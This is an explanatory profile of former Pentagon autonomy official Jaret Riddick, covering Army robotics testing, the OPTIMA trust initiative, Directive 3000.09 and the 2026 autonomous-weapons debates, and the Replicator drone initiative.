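# Jaret Riddick on Military Autonomy, Robotics and the Pentagon's Adoption of AI

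## Riddick's career and what he means by autonomy

Jaret C. Riddick is an engineer and former US defense official who worked for about two decades on military vehicles, robotics and autonomous systems. He ran vehicle research at the US Army Research Laboratory, then became the Pentagon's Principal Director for Autonomy, coordinating the department's research on machines that act with little human direction. He later wrote on defense technology, AI policy and universities as a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). He has argued that military robots should become soldiers' teammates instead of tools, and that the Pentagon is better at developing autonomous systems than at delivering them in quantity.

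Riddick's views are worth taking seriously mainly because he has worked in the laboratory, in the office that oversaw weapons purchases and in the office that coordinates research across the services. Few people who comment on military autonomy have worked in all three. However, his authority in those jobs was narrower than the titles suggest, and his public record is small.

### From vehicle structures to robots

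Riddick earned a bachelor's degree in mechanical engineering at Howard University, a master's in the same subject at North Carolina A&T State University and a doctorate in engineering mechanics at Virginia Tech. Howard and North Carolina A&T are historically Black colleges and universities (HBCUs), the kind of institution he later wrote about most. He joined the Army Research Laboratory in 2002, in a mechanics division housed at NASA's Langley Research Center. In 2012 the laboratory chose him to lead a team on structural integrity and durability at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland, according to the U.S. Army's *Laboratory names vehicle technology director* (2018).

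Riddick specialized in how vehicle structures carry loads and wear out. As late as 2018 he listed his research interest as 3D-printed parts that adapt to damage, and by then he had published more than 50 refereed articles and conference papers. He came to robotics through work on vehicles rather than software. That background is relevant to his views on artificial intelligence, because he has managed people who write autonomy software, but none of his published biographies mentions him writing it himself.

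Riddick had two temporary postings at headquarters before 2018. In the first, he was deputy director of the air systems portfolio in the Army's research and technology office. In the second, he worked in the Pentagon office that then supervised both research and purchasing. He coordinated oversight of the tactical wheeled vehicle programs there, including the Joint Light Tactical Vehicle, an armored truck program worth $6 billion according to Defense News' *Dr. Jaret C. Riddick*. He also served as interim coordinator for policy on autonomy, robotics and unmanned systems. The second posting is the closest his known career comes to buying equipment, though he oversaw purchases rather than making them.

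In February 2018 the Army announced that he would direct the laboratory's Vehicle Technology Directorate. It had about 120 staff and $40 million a year for work on propulsion, vehicle mechanics, logistics and what the Army called platform intelligence. Riddick described much of its output as "knowledge products," research meant to help senior leaders decide what the Army should develop and buy. The directorate did not build vehicles for the field, and he contrasted its research with the hardware work of the Army's engineering centers in Alabama and Michigan.

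### The proving ground at Graces Quarters

The most tangible thing he left behind at the laboratory is a test site. Graces Quarters is a peninsula north of Baltimore where the Army once tested nerve gas, and the land later became a Superfund site, the federal designation for places that need a toxic cleanup. During Riddick's time as director the laboratory turned part of it into the Robotics Research Collaboration Campus. The U.S. Army gives its size as about 200 acres out of roughly 700. (AFCEA's *Army Robots Gain Real-World Testbed*, an article from the military communications association's magazine, has five square kilometers, which would be larger than the whole 700 acres.)

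A laboratory needs its own wood and marsh so that it can test code repeatedly without long delays. Geoffrey Slipher, who headed the autonomous systems division, told AFCEA that much of the code arriving from university partners was "extremely brittle." It worked in a handful of settings and failed outside them. Fixing it means making it fail, repairing it and trying again many times, which is slow if every trial requires hauling equipment across the country to a range someone else controls. David Baran, who led the robotics intelligence branch, said his team could put up a street with roadblocks in specified places within a couple of weeks. They were building a small village out of shipping containers for these tests.

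Riddick's own case for the site rested largely on data, which he called "worth its weight in gold to a researcher." He also wanted to use its network links to study how a headquarters might command a distant robot while an enemy restricts the available bandwidth. Baran acknowledged that the campus has no desert and covers far fewer kilometers than real operational areas.

In early 2021, researchers ran the first fully autonomous tests at the campus with an unmanned ground vehicle. Until then they had relied on simulation, which the Army's program manager for the site, Jeffrey Westrich, said only roughly approximates physical terrain. The campus remained in use after Riddick left the laboratory. The Army Research Laboratory's *Robotics & Autonomy Showcase* invited government, industry and university guests to demonstrations there on August 27, 2026.

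Riddick's last job at the laboratory was Director of Strategic Initiatives. He carried out the laboratory's business strategy, set up its office for diversity, equity and inclusion, and coordinated its part in Project Convergence, a series of Army experiments in linking sensors and weapons.

### What a Principal Director can and cannot do

Riddick was Principal Director for Autonomy by October 2021, the date of an official biography hosted by the University of Colorado Boulder. He worked in the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, the Pentagon's technology office, and reported to its director for modernization. According to the biography, he was responsible for "unifying and advancing" the department's strategy in robotic and autonomous systems.

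The work begins with a roadmap, a plan for taking a technology from early science into use. *Defense Innovation and Research* (McQuiston, 2021), a statement to a Senate subcommittee by the technology office's acting head, described such roadmaps for 11 modernization priorities. A Principal Director also tracks who is doing what inside the department and in other agencies, companies, universities and foreign countries, and brings those people together.

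Riddick led Operational Trust in Mission Autonomy (OPTIMA), an initiative on trusted autonomy that opened with a meeting at Purdue University in late June 2022. Organizers split academics, investors and officials into mixed teams to help draft a roadmap for measuring trust in autonomous technology, according to the National Security Innovation Network (2022), the Pentagon program office that supported the event. Potomac Officers Club's *Jaret Riddick* reports that as Principal Director he also led work with allies on autonomy for undersea warfare and supplied analysis for a new university-affiliated research center.

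Riddick's listed duties do not include buying weapons or setting rules on when a machine may use force. In 2018 the Pentagon split its old acquisition and technology office in two and gave acquisition to a separate under secretary. Even on research, a Principal Director has to persuade more than command. In the defense law for fiscal 2021, Congress told the technology office to name a senior official to coordinate research in each critical technology area. But a year earlier it had removed the office's authority to supervise how the department allocates research and engineering resources.

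In *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026), Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the Pentagon's research and engineering office cannot certify the budgets of the Army, Navy and Air Force departments, which limits its power to make their spending match department-wide priorities. The research office had also issued no guidance on what a roadmap should contain or how much each department should invest to follow one. The audit began in July 2024, well after Riddick had left, so it did not assess his tenure. But the office lacks this budget power no matter who works there. Even if every service praised a Principal Director's plan for autonomy, each could still fund something else.

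### After the Pentagon

Riddick moved to CSET between September 2022 and March 2023, though no public biography gives the date. The National Security Innovation Network's *NSIN at Defense Tech Week* (2022) lists him as a speaker on September 13, 2022, with the title Principal Director, and the earliest article on his CSET page dates from March 2023.

His departure from CSET is harder to date. CSET was still presenting him as its analyst in July 2025, but its biography now says he "was" a senior fellow. *Jaret Riddick, Ph.D*, a consultancy's profile of him that was online by May 2026, lists him among the firm's senior advisers and describes his CSET residency as recently completed. The advisory role is his latest recorded post, but the profile gives no start date for it.

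The consultancy's profile also somewhat overstates Riddick's experience, which is unusual but comes mostly from laboratory work. The profile credits him with nearly two decades of shaping defense technology strategy "at the highest levels" of government. According to his official Pentagon biography, he spent nearly twenty years as a research engineer and technical leader at the Army Research Laboratory, and he did not lead the structures team during the first ten.

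### Remote operation, automation and autonomy

Riddick tends to use the word "autonomy" without defining it. His meaning is clearest in AFCEA's *Army Robots Prepare to Go to School*, an interview from around 2018. Army robots at that time were teleoperated, or steered by a person with a remote control, and the laboratory was working toward vehicles that could maneuver by themselves alongside soldiers. His usage fits a general definition of autonomy as a system's ability to pursue a goal in changing conditions with little or no human direction.

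Suppose a ground robot has to carry supplies through a wood. In remote operation, a soldier watches the picture from the robot's camera and steers it around the trees by radio. The soldier interprets the scene and makes every decision, so if a ravine or a jammer cuts the signal, the robot stops or, at best, runs a prepared response such as backing up along its own tracks.

Engineers could instead load a fixed route into the robot before it sets off. They call this automation because the machine carries out steps that people laid down in advance, for conditions they foresaw. The robot might look autonomous, since nobody steers it and a dead radio wouldn't stop it, but it can't find a way around a fallen tree. It either hits the tree or halts because a programmer wrote a rule about halting.

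An autonomous robot is given a destination and works out its own route. Its software estimates the robot's position, builds a picture of the ground from sensor data, and computes a path, repeating the cycle as the picture changes. If a fallen tree blocks the way, the software computes a path around it. If the robot loses its link to a distant driver, it keeps going because it doesn't need the driver to choose its path. The Army calls its own collection of such programs the autonomy stack. Its main jobs include position-finding (localization), planning and analyzing sensor data.

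Woodland is a hard test of a robot's autonomy. The terrain in the 2021 trials at Graces Quarters changed erratically and included fallen branches, large rocks, dense shrubbery and bodies of water. Baran wanted experiments in which a barrier forces a robot to reroute, and the code Slipher calls "brittle" works on one patch of ground but fails on the next. Researchers could also test whether a robot can distinguish a fallen branch from an obstacle placed by an enemy, which may mark an ambush.

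Losing the radio link is central to the military case for autonomy. Riddick told AFCEA that tactical drones would gradually gain autonomy so that they could work without communication networks in areas where an enemy tries to keep US forces out. He saw a difficulty that commercial developers mostly avoid, which is that AI at the time depended on large datasets and ready access to stored information, while a battlefield offers sparse, sometimes unreliable data and perhaps no connection. "The challenges around intelligence in a complex military environment are extreme," he said, and he did not expect commercial industry to solve them without a push from military research.

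A robot can also be autonomous in some tasks and not in others. It might find its own way through the trees while a soldier studies the camera feed and decides what to report. Its ability to navigate is separate from whether it is allowed to shoot. A supply robot that navigates perfectly is not an autonomous weapon system, because that term means a system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

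Riddick distinguished remote operation from autonomy when he wrote about the war in Ukraine. In a September 2023 article for CSET on delivering autonomy to the battlefield, he described the "uncrewed, remotely-piloted systems" used there as foreshadowing what autonomy would do. The two are easy to confuse because "uncrewed" covers both a drone flown by a remote pilot and one that finds its own way home. Riddick does not specify in the interview or the article how much human direction a system can have and still count as autonomous.

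### The public record

Riddick wrote his engineering papers while he was a researcher. As a laboratory director, he gave interviews and was quoted in Army releases, mostly about what robots might do one day. As Principal Director, he spoke at public events such as the Purdue meeting. Those remarks set out the department's aims, so they are weaker evidence of his personal opinions than what he wrote after leaving.

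Riddick's later writing consists of short articles and op-eds, several of them co-authored. He wrote with Cole McFaul on lessons from the war in Ukraine, Brendan Oliss on HBCUs, and Hayes Meredith on regional industrial policy. Defense One's *Jaret Riddick* lists an op-ed urging the Pentagon to invest in HBCUs, and he wrote another on great power competition for DefenseScoop, a defense technology news site. CSET's page lists fourteen items, including two news stories that quote him. Six concern HBCUs or the system that ranks American universities by research activity, and only the September 2023 article is explicitly about battlefield autonomy. Although he once headed the coordination of autonomy research, he has published more about universities than about autonomous systems, so much of the evidence for his views on those systems comes from interviews and that one article.

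Riddick does not appear in any known congressional witness list or transcript, and CSET's page mentions no testimony. When the technology office made its case to Senate appropriators in April 2021, the witnesses were McQuiston and the director of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research.

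## Robots as teammates, trust, and the use of force

Riddick gave his fullest account of what military robots should become in an interview in the December 2018 issue of SIGNAL, AFCEA's magazine, when he had led the Army laboratory's vehicle research for less than a year. "We are going from [robots as] tools to teammates," he said. The laboratory kept the idea, and in a later AFCEA article, *Improving Battle Buddy Bots*, the Army roboticist Ethan Stump uses almost the same terms to describe research on robots that take spoken instructions.

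In what engineers call human-machine teaming, a soldier shares a task with a robot instead of directing it as a tool, and each adjusts to what the other does. Riddick described to AFCEA a robot that would sense a soldier's condition and needs and change its behavior to suit. It would take on dull, dirty and dangerous jobs, and in some operations it might go in first. This would leave the soldier, whom he considered the most highly developed sensor on the team, more attention for higher-level decisions.

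### The path to a teammate

AFCEA compared the robots' development to a degree program. They would begin as remotely operated machines, then work as guided apprentices, and finally become skilled operators alongside soldiers. Riddick expected them to gain independence in steps as the technology improved. In the interview, he didn't name any test that a robot would have to pass before moving up a step.

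He was also thinking about how to move "heterogeneous teams in space and time," meaning groups of crewed and uncrewed vehicles that keep pace with each other in an operation. At the time, the Army planned to have two crewed and four uncrewed prototype ground vehicles by the end of fiscal 2019, and wanted its next tactical drone to fly in teams with future helicopters.

Riddick named power as an obstacle, along with unreliable battlefield data and lost radio links. A force with many robots needs a lot of energy far from any supply, and he thought providing it would take "disruptive breakthroughs." His laboratory was studying engines that can run on several fuels and robots that scavenge energy from their surroundings.

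Riddick also thought that legged robots might make better teammates than wheeled or tracked ones in close fighting on complex ground. He told AFCEA that legged robots might begin to appear in three to five years, between late 2021 and late 2023, as part of the Army's next-generation combat vehicle effort. He did not say whether "appear" meant as prototypes or in ordinary units. He expected robots with stronger teaming abilities to come later.

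The Army's later accounts still describe research. In the U.S. Army's *Army advances research in robotics, AI and autonomy* (2025), a program manager reported that vehicles could cross dense vegetation by themselves at operational speeds, which is progress on the woodland problem that the laboratory was studying at Graces Quarters. Other researchers had demonstrated robots that converse with soldiers in ordinary language, and were building software to help soldiers tell when and why a robot has deviated from its plan. The article mentions no unit that had received any of this technology.

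*Defining Autonomy*, a mid-2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found the same gap across all armed forces. It concludes that nobody has fielded a machine that can take a goal, plan a route, find a target and choose how to strike it entirely by itself. Most uncrewed systems still depend on a continuous link to an operator. A typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with one small drone occupies three to six people, whereas Riddick envisioned robots freeing up soldiers. Neither source inventories Army equipment, so they don't show whether legged robots arrived on time, but they suggest that the full teammate he described was still a research goal in 2026.

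### OPTIMA and the attempt to measure trust

A capable robot is of little use if soldiers won't rely on it, and by 2022 trust was Riddick's main subject at the Pentagon. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system, while trustworthiness is whether the system deserves that reliance. A soldier may rely on an untrustworthy robot or refuse to use a trustworthy one.

The Purdue summit that opened OPTIMA, Riddick's initiative on trusted autonomy, ran on June 28 and 29, 2022. Purdue University's *Summit on Trusted Autonomy Research and Technology (START)* reports an attendance of 68 academics, 23 people from the Defense Department, 12 from venture investing and 15 others, including staff from Boeing and several small firms. The department's people came mostly from laboratories, research agencies and headquarters offices, and few soldiers who would have to rely on the machines seem to have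 attended.

The organizers set the participants three problems, which appear in NSIN's *Summit on Trusted Autonomy Research & Technology*, the agenda:

- Find measures of how people perceive and trust autonomous systems, and methods to measure and modify that trust.
- Find measures of a machine's trustworthiness, and techniques by which the machine could improve it while operating.
- Measure how well a human-machine team performs and how far trust runs in both directions, then adjust that trust to help the mission.

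Trying to "modify" soldiers' trust, as the human-trust problem proposes, is risky because raising it without improving the robot may make them less safe. The organizers made trustworthiness a separate problem, which guards against this as long as somebody compares the two results. A machine's trust in a person is the least familiar of the three ideas. In practice, it might mean that a robot gives less weight to corrections from an operator who is exhausted or has lost the video feed.

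Participants produced more than 2,000 thoughts and ideas in the brainstorming sessions, according to Purdue, though that number shows little beyond how busy the two days were. The ideas were meant to inform OPTIMA's roadmap, which was to cover several years of research and investment.

Riddick told the summit that the main goal was to "deliver trusted autonomy on the battlefield," the National Security Innovation Network (NSIN) reported. At a public discussion that September, he said he wanted OPTIMA to be "not another mandate, but a value proposition." NSIN published that remark without further explanation, but he seems to have wanted developers and the services to adopt trust measures because they found them useful. This approach suited an office that could not order the services to spend money. However, managers who expect their program to score badly can decline a voluntary measurement.

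In June 2022, Riddick said he wanted to deliver trust "as a product so that we can quantify it." *Using Human-Machine Teaming to Accelerate Operational Trust in Mission Autonomy*, by Tschan, O'Brien and Langford, quotes this remark, so the slides must be from that month or later despite their 2021 copyright line. All three worked on the project for the Aerospace Corporation, with funding from Riddick's part of the Pentagon in support of OPTIMA.

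The Aerospace team built a small prototype in which a person and a machine each give an answer and a reason based on the same data, and a human coordinator compares them. If the person labels a dog a collie and the machine labels it a Shetland sheepdog, the coordinator checks which part of the picture the machine relied on and can send the case back for retraining. Checking the reasons is more informative than counting right answers, because a machine can be right for a bad reason and then fail when the background changes. But the prototype was at the lowest of the team's six levels of autonomy, where a person does the whole job while the machine observes and records.

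It is unclear what became of OPTIMA after that, but the Pentagon continued with the subject under another name. Undated Department of Defense slides, *Secure, Robust and Scalable AI/Autonomy*, describe a Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE), based at the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research center. Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable a system is. The center was to develop standards for evidence about AI systems and run experiments with soldiers using prototypes. The slides don't mention OPTIMA, so they aren't evidence that CaTE grew out of it, and they contain plans rather than results. The department planned to expand this work only "as funding allows."

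### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows why calibration matters. Suppose a supply robot picks a safe route 95% of the time on the test range and 70% under jamming. If it picks a bad route, soldiers spend 10 hours recovering it. Scouting the route first takes 2 hours and always prevents this.

On a clear day, sending the robot alone loses an average of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 hours per run, compared with 2 hours for scouting. Under jamming, it loses 0.30 × 10 = 3 hours, so scouting takes less time. The two options are equal at a failure rate of 2 ÷ 10 = 20%, so soldiers should send the robot alone if it is right more than 80% of the time in the conditions they face.

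Now take 100 runs, half of them under jamming:

| What the soldiers do | Hours on 50 clear runs | Hours on 50 jammed runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always send the robot alone | 25 | 150 | 175 |
| Always scout first | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Scout only under jamming | 25 | 100 | 125 |

In this example, trusting the robot too little does more harm than trusting it too much. Soldiers waste 50 hours when they trust it too much under jamming, but 75 when they trust it too little on clear days, and the unnecessary scouting also puts them in danger.

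A commander who saw only a single trust score, the robot's 82.5% average across all 100 runs, would always send it alone because that score is above the break-even point. This would lose 50 hours compared with the best policy. The average also depends on how often the enemy uses jamming. If jamming affects 80 runs instead of 50, the score falls to 75% even though the robot hasn't changed.

The example also shows why team performance needs its own measure. Suppose engineers add a light that reliably comes on when the robot detects jamming. The robot's routes are no better, but soldiers now know when to scout, so the total can fall from 175 hours to 125. A questionnaire about soldiers' trust in the robot might not capture this improvement at all.

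The required reliability also depends on how serious a mistake would be. If recovery took 60 hours, even a 95% success rate would be too low to justify sending the robot alone, since the average loss would be 3 hours, compared with 2 for scouting. With a weapon, a mistake may kill a civilian or an ally, and no number of saved hours obviously offsets that.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) is the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons. It dates from 2012 and was revised on January 25, 2023. It requires developers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a person has selected. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each target. A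 commander can exercise judgment earlier, when deciding where, when and against what to use the weapon.

Many of the other requirements concern whether the person using the system can judge well. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the department must test and evaluate hardware and software, train operators to understand what the system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions, and give them an interface they can readily understand. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* also requires feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These rules concern calibrated trust, though they don't use the term.

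Senior officials must also review certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Some systems are exempt, including supervised defenses against sudden or massed attacks, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need."

Outsiders have had little chance to see whether the review works. The defense news site Breaking Defense reported in 2023 that, according to earlier Pentagon statements, no weapon had needed it, either because no program had combined enough autonomy with enough lethality or because any that did had received a waiver. Later that year officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the process, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The categories present another difficulty, since the military fields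 some weapons as semi-autonomous only because policy forbids their autonomous use, as Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. A change of policy could therefore turn them into autonomous weapons without any new hardware.

### The 2026 debate

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, cites rapid change in AI and holds commanders accountable for protecting Americans' privacy and civil liberties. The update was still pending in late July, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline.

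The speed of the rewrite worried some in Congress. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter how the department would protect US troops and allies if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

Days earlier, the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own rules in its draft of the annual defense authorization bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would write the existing review process into law while urging the military to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. To meet the draft's requirements for human judgment, people would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would have to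 log failures and near misses in a central repository. The draft would prohibit AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but not from helping to choose nuclear targets.

The committee would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that weapons work against an enemy who adapts, but the department's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

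The House subcommittee on cyber and innovation instead wanted guidelines for software that recommends targets or otherwise shapes a decision to use force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Such guidelines would cover a case the usual picture of an autonomous weapon leaves out, in which a person approves the use of force but has no practical basis for disagreeing with the software's choice.

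By mid-October the full House had passed its 2027 defense authorization bill, while the Senate version had cleared only committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. On October 22, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress was still urging lawmakers to include strong limits. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was building an organization around these weapons. Hegseth announced a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, and an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for it by December 2, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

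### Should a human have to approve each target?

The Senate committee's draft does not include a firm rule that a person must decide on each attack. In a June 3 letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and two other advocacy groups asked the armed services committees to require by law that a human operator approve every target, with enough time and information to exercise real judgment. The signers included a former Army general counsel and a former Pentagon director of AI policy.

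Their best argument is that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has no clear definition and that the executive branch can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress. They also argue that AI systems remain unreliable and that some failures surface only in real conditions, as with the robot that scores 95% on the range. The group's poll, in which 75% of Americans wanted meaningful human judgment in lethal decisions, is weaker support because the alternative in the question was leaving such decisions entirely to AI, which people can reject without wanting a person to approve every shot.

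A firm rule requiring human approval has a military drawback, because approval needs a working communications link. If jamming cuts the link, the weapon cannot attack, which gives an enemy one more reason to jam. CSIS warns that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" when Russia is learning from autonomous systems in combat. It calls those Russian systems fully autonomous in one passage, which seems inconsistent with its own finding that nobody has fielded full autonomy. CSIS recommends experiments on US training grounds and a broader definition that would bring targeting software under the directive, neither of which requires giving up human approval in combat.

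It is also unclear how much human approval achieves, since a tired operator who accepts every recommendation can technically comply with a rule without adding any judgment. Some experts think designers can build checks into the weapon, and Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that this makes "human oversight" even harder to define. Limits on area, time and type of target would keep working after the link to the operator fails. But they would reflect only what the designers foresaw, and a person's judgment is most valuable in unusual situations.

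The case for having a person approve each target seems strongest for weapons that attack people where civilians may be present. It is much weaker for missile defense, where the target is a machine and a person may have only seconds to respond. A rule strict enough for the first use would be unworkable for the second.

### What the teammate model leaves open

Riddick did not settle who should decide to fire in either the SIGNAL interview or his reported remarks on OPTIMA. In the interview, he expected soldiers to make the "high-level" decisions, but these may include whether to attack a village and not which figure in a doorway to shoot. He thought faster decisions would make the force safer and "more lethal," and he listed long-range fires and missile defense among the areas that might benefit from robotics. He left the use of a robotic teammate "for the warfighter to figure out."

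In his model, a good teammate takes on more of the work when its partner is tired or overloaded. This is useful for carrying supplies, but an armed robot that did the same would take over more of the decision to fire just when the soldier was least able to supervise it, unless its designers excluded that decision from the work it could take on.

Calling a robot a "teammate" also does little to show who is responsible for its errors. Suppose a robot leading a squad loses its link and shoots a farmer. A human soldier who shot the farmer could face a court-martial, but a robot can't. The directive puts a duty of care on the people who authorize, direct or operate the weapon, and the Senate draft calls for "ultimate human responsibility." Neither settles how to divide the blame among a commander who sent the robot into an area with jamming, an operator who relied on its test score and an engineer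 who never tested it under jamming.

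## From research projects to autonomous systems in quantity

After leaving the Pentagon, Riddick argued in a September 2023 article for CSET that the department was good at research on autonomy but bad at delivering the results. He was responding to Replicator, an initiative that Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks had announced on August 28. Hicks wanted to counter China's advantage in numbers by fielding thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. The systems would be "attritable," meaning cheap enough that a commander could accept losing them.

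### The September 2023 argument

Riddick credits decades of investment by the Pentagon and industry with taking autonomy from basic discovery to prototypes and experiments. This work also produced studies, technical solutions and better-informed requirements (the official statements of what a new system must do), but none of these delivers a machine to soldiers.

Riddick blamed the gap on organization. The Pentagon had built a network of innovation labs, hubs and centers that was good at attracting startups but had little connection to the offices that buy equipment in quantity. The combatant commands, the headquarters that would fight with the machines, gave their views only occasionally. A developer could therefore finish a good prototype that no buyer had budgeted for and no commander had requested. Riddick wanted the Pentagon's leaders to turn this network into an "innovation adoption"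 enterprise, organized around delivering systems to forces.

The article is most useful on engineering. The Pentagon had learned from past programs, he wrote, that software infrastructure is the most critical part of an autonomy program. He meant collecting data, labeling it, and "DevOps," the tools and routines developers use to continually build, test and update software.

A team building a robot truck might train its software to recognize fallen trees, using thousands of images in which people have marked the trees. The team needs storage for the images, computers for training, and a set of tests to rerun after every change, in case the new version fails at something the old one could do. A second team building a scout robot for the same woods needs nearly all of this again.

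A manager under pressure to deliver a truck will spend the money on that rather than on infrastructure. Riddick warned that if each program had to build its own infrastructure, some would have no data libraries, some would duplicate others' work, and some would rely on government-written tools that weren't good enough for production.

He proposed that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) supply the infrastructure to everyone through an "autonomy enterprise platform." It would offer shared cloud computing, stores of sensor data, help labeling data, commercial testing tools and advice on evaluation. CDAO would not write the autonomy software or issue new standards. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the military, would carry out Replicator. Once Replicator had succeeded, CDAO would take over long-term coordination of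 buyers and commanders.

The article does not settle how much power CDAO should have. Riddick warns against "establishing another oversight office," but elsewhere he calls for "a focused entity empowered to oversee and drive" delivery and suggests CDAO for the role. An office that only lends out tools can't make the Army buy anything, which was also a weakness of his own former job. Giving CDAO the power to do so would make it another oversight office.

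Riddick reported that the services feared, among other things, rigid rules from above and waiting in a queue for decisions. The wait is a serious objection even to a platform with no formal authority. If 40 programs apply at once and CDAO's staff can clear two a week for security, the last one waits 20 weeks. A program that could have set up its own storage in 10 weeks would have been better off doing so. Riddick asked whether CDAO had the staff for the extra work but didn't answer.

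Letting programs opt out would limit the delays, but each one that left might take its data with it. Sharing data also helps some programs more than others. Pictures of woodland help both the truck and the scout robot but do little for an underwater drone that navigates by sonar. His case is strongest for computing and test tools, which most programs need, and for data from machines that work in similar places.

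CDAO already runs a shared service called Advana, a platform for managing and analyzing the department's data, according to budget material reproduced in HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Dem/Val Activities*. This is some evidence that it could run another, though testing robot software against sensor recordings is a different job.

### The bill and the $50 million

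Riddick took his framework from the Autonomous Systems Adoption and Policy Act, or ASAP Act, which Representatives Rob Wittman, a Virginia Republican, and Dutch Ruppersberger, a Maryland Democrat, introduced on May 9, 2023. The bill, U.S. Congress' *To establish a Joint Autonomy Office in the Department of Defense* (2023), would have given the Pentagon 120 days after enactment to set up an office that would speed delivery of autonomous systems to users and develop a department-wide scheme for classifying autonomous capabilities. Breaking Defense reported Wittman's complaint that the Pentagon's work on autonomy was "still very fragmented" and needed a single home.

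Riddick thought the bill could guide CDAO even if Congress never created the new office Wittman wanted. Wittman got the proposal into that year's House defense policy bill, according to Inside Defense, but it is unclear whether any of it survived into the final law. AGORA's legislative database entry, *HR3168, 2023, Joint Autonomy Office Establishment*, lists the original bill as dead.

The money is also hard to trace. Riddick cited a July 2023 report by Senate appropriators that recommended an extra $50 million for CDAO to create the platform. Congress passed the final spending law in March 2024. Its explanatory statement, printed in the Congressional Record (2024), directed the Pentagon to comply with the Senate report's language except where the statement contradicted it. That general instruction doesn't establish that CDAO received the $50 million or built the platform.

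### What Riddick took from Ukraine

Riddick had made the same complaint about procurement before Replicator existed. In spring 2023, he and Cole McFaul, a CSET research analyst, published a short letter in *Issues in Science and Technology*, "Lessons From the Ukraine-Russia War," responding to an article on South Korean defense research. They praised Ukraine's forces for quickly adopting civilian technology, and cited 3D printing, AI software for voice recognition and translation, and commercial satellite sensing as examples of technologies that had mattered in the war. The letter doesn't mention drones or autonomy.

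Riddick and McFaul saw South Korea as a warning. Its arms exports had passed $17 billion in 2022, but large companies made almost 90% of defense sales, which left little room for small, inventive ones. They thought the United States had much the same problem, and quoted a 2021 CSET report's finding that "defense innovation is disconnected from defense procurement." Riddick repeated that point almost word for word in September. In the letter, he and McFaul also endorsed the South Korean authors' recommendations as close to the Pentagon's own efforts to speed up adoption. But those authors wanted to put long-term research ahead of the armed forces' immediate needs, which fits less well with Riddick's later work.

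Riddick's September article treated Ukraine's drones as only a foretaste of autonomy, and later evidence supports his caution. A 2025 CSIS study, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, found that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield" in Ukraine, mainly because AI was not good enough.

Ukraine itself has claimed more, saying in 2023 that it was already using autonomous drones to hit Russian targets without human oversight, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2025). Part of the disagreement may be about definitions. A drone that keeps flying at a chosen target after its pilot loses the video feed is unsupervised for a few seconds, but it hasn't found its own way through changing conditions. Ukraine's statement also deserves less weight than an outside assessment because it is a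 government's description of its own weapons in wartime.

The situation in 2026 is only somewhat different. CSIS later found that nobody, including Ukraine and Russia, has fielded full autonomy. In an August study of the US military's use of AI, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported that drone autonomy was improving but "still requires significant pilot involvement." Buyers who expect to order finished autonomous systems in bulk may therefore be disappointed, however well the Pentagon organizes its purchasing.

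Ukraine could make 10 million drones a year by late 2025, according to *Harnessing Ukraine’s Drone Innovations to Advance* (2025) from KSE Institute, a research group at the Kyiv School of Economics. The institute thought American procurement, built for complex programs with long cycles, was holding the United States back. Riddick tends to treat autonomy and quantity as one goal, but Ukraine's experience suggests that a country can achieve quantity without much autonomy.

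Autonomy becomes more valuable as the number of drones grows. If a strike with one small drone occupies three to six people, as CSIS found, then 1,000 simultaneous strikes would occupy 3,000 to 6,000. With enough drones, a force runs out of pilots first, which is the best reason to think Riddick was right about the shift toward autonomous systems in quantity.

### What became of Replicator

Replicator had strong supporters at the start. CNAS's *Obstacles and Opportunities for Transformative Change* (2023), testimony to a House panel that October, called it necessary for reversing a "death spiral" of rising costs and shrinking numbers of major weapons. At the same hearing, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute noted that officials had said little about the program beyond its target (*House Armed Services Committee*). Riddick joined a CSET panel on the initiative that November.

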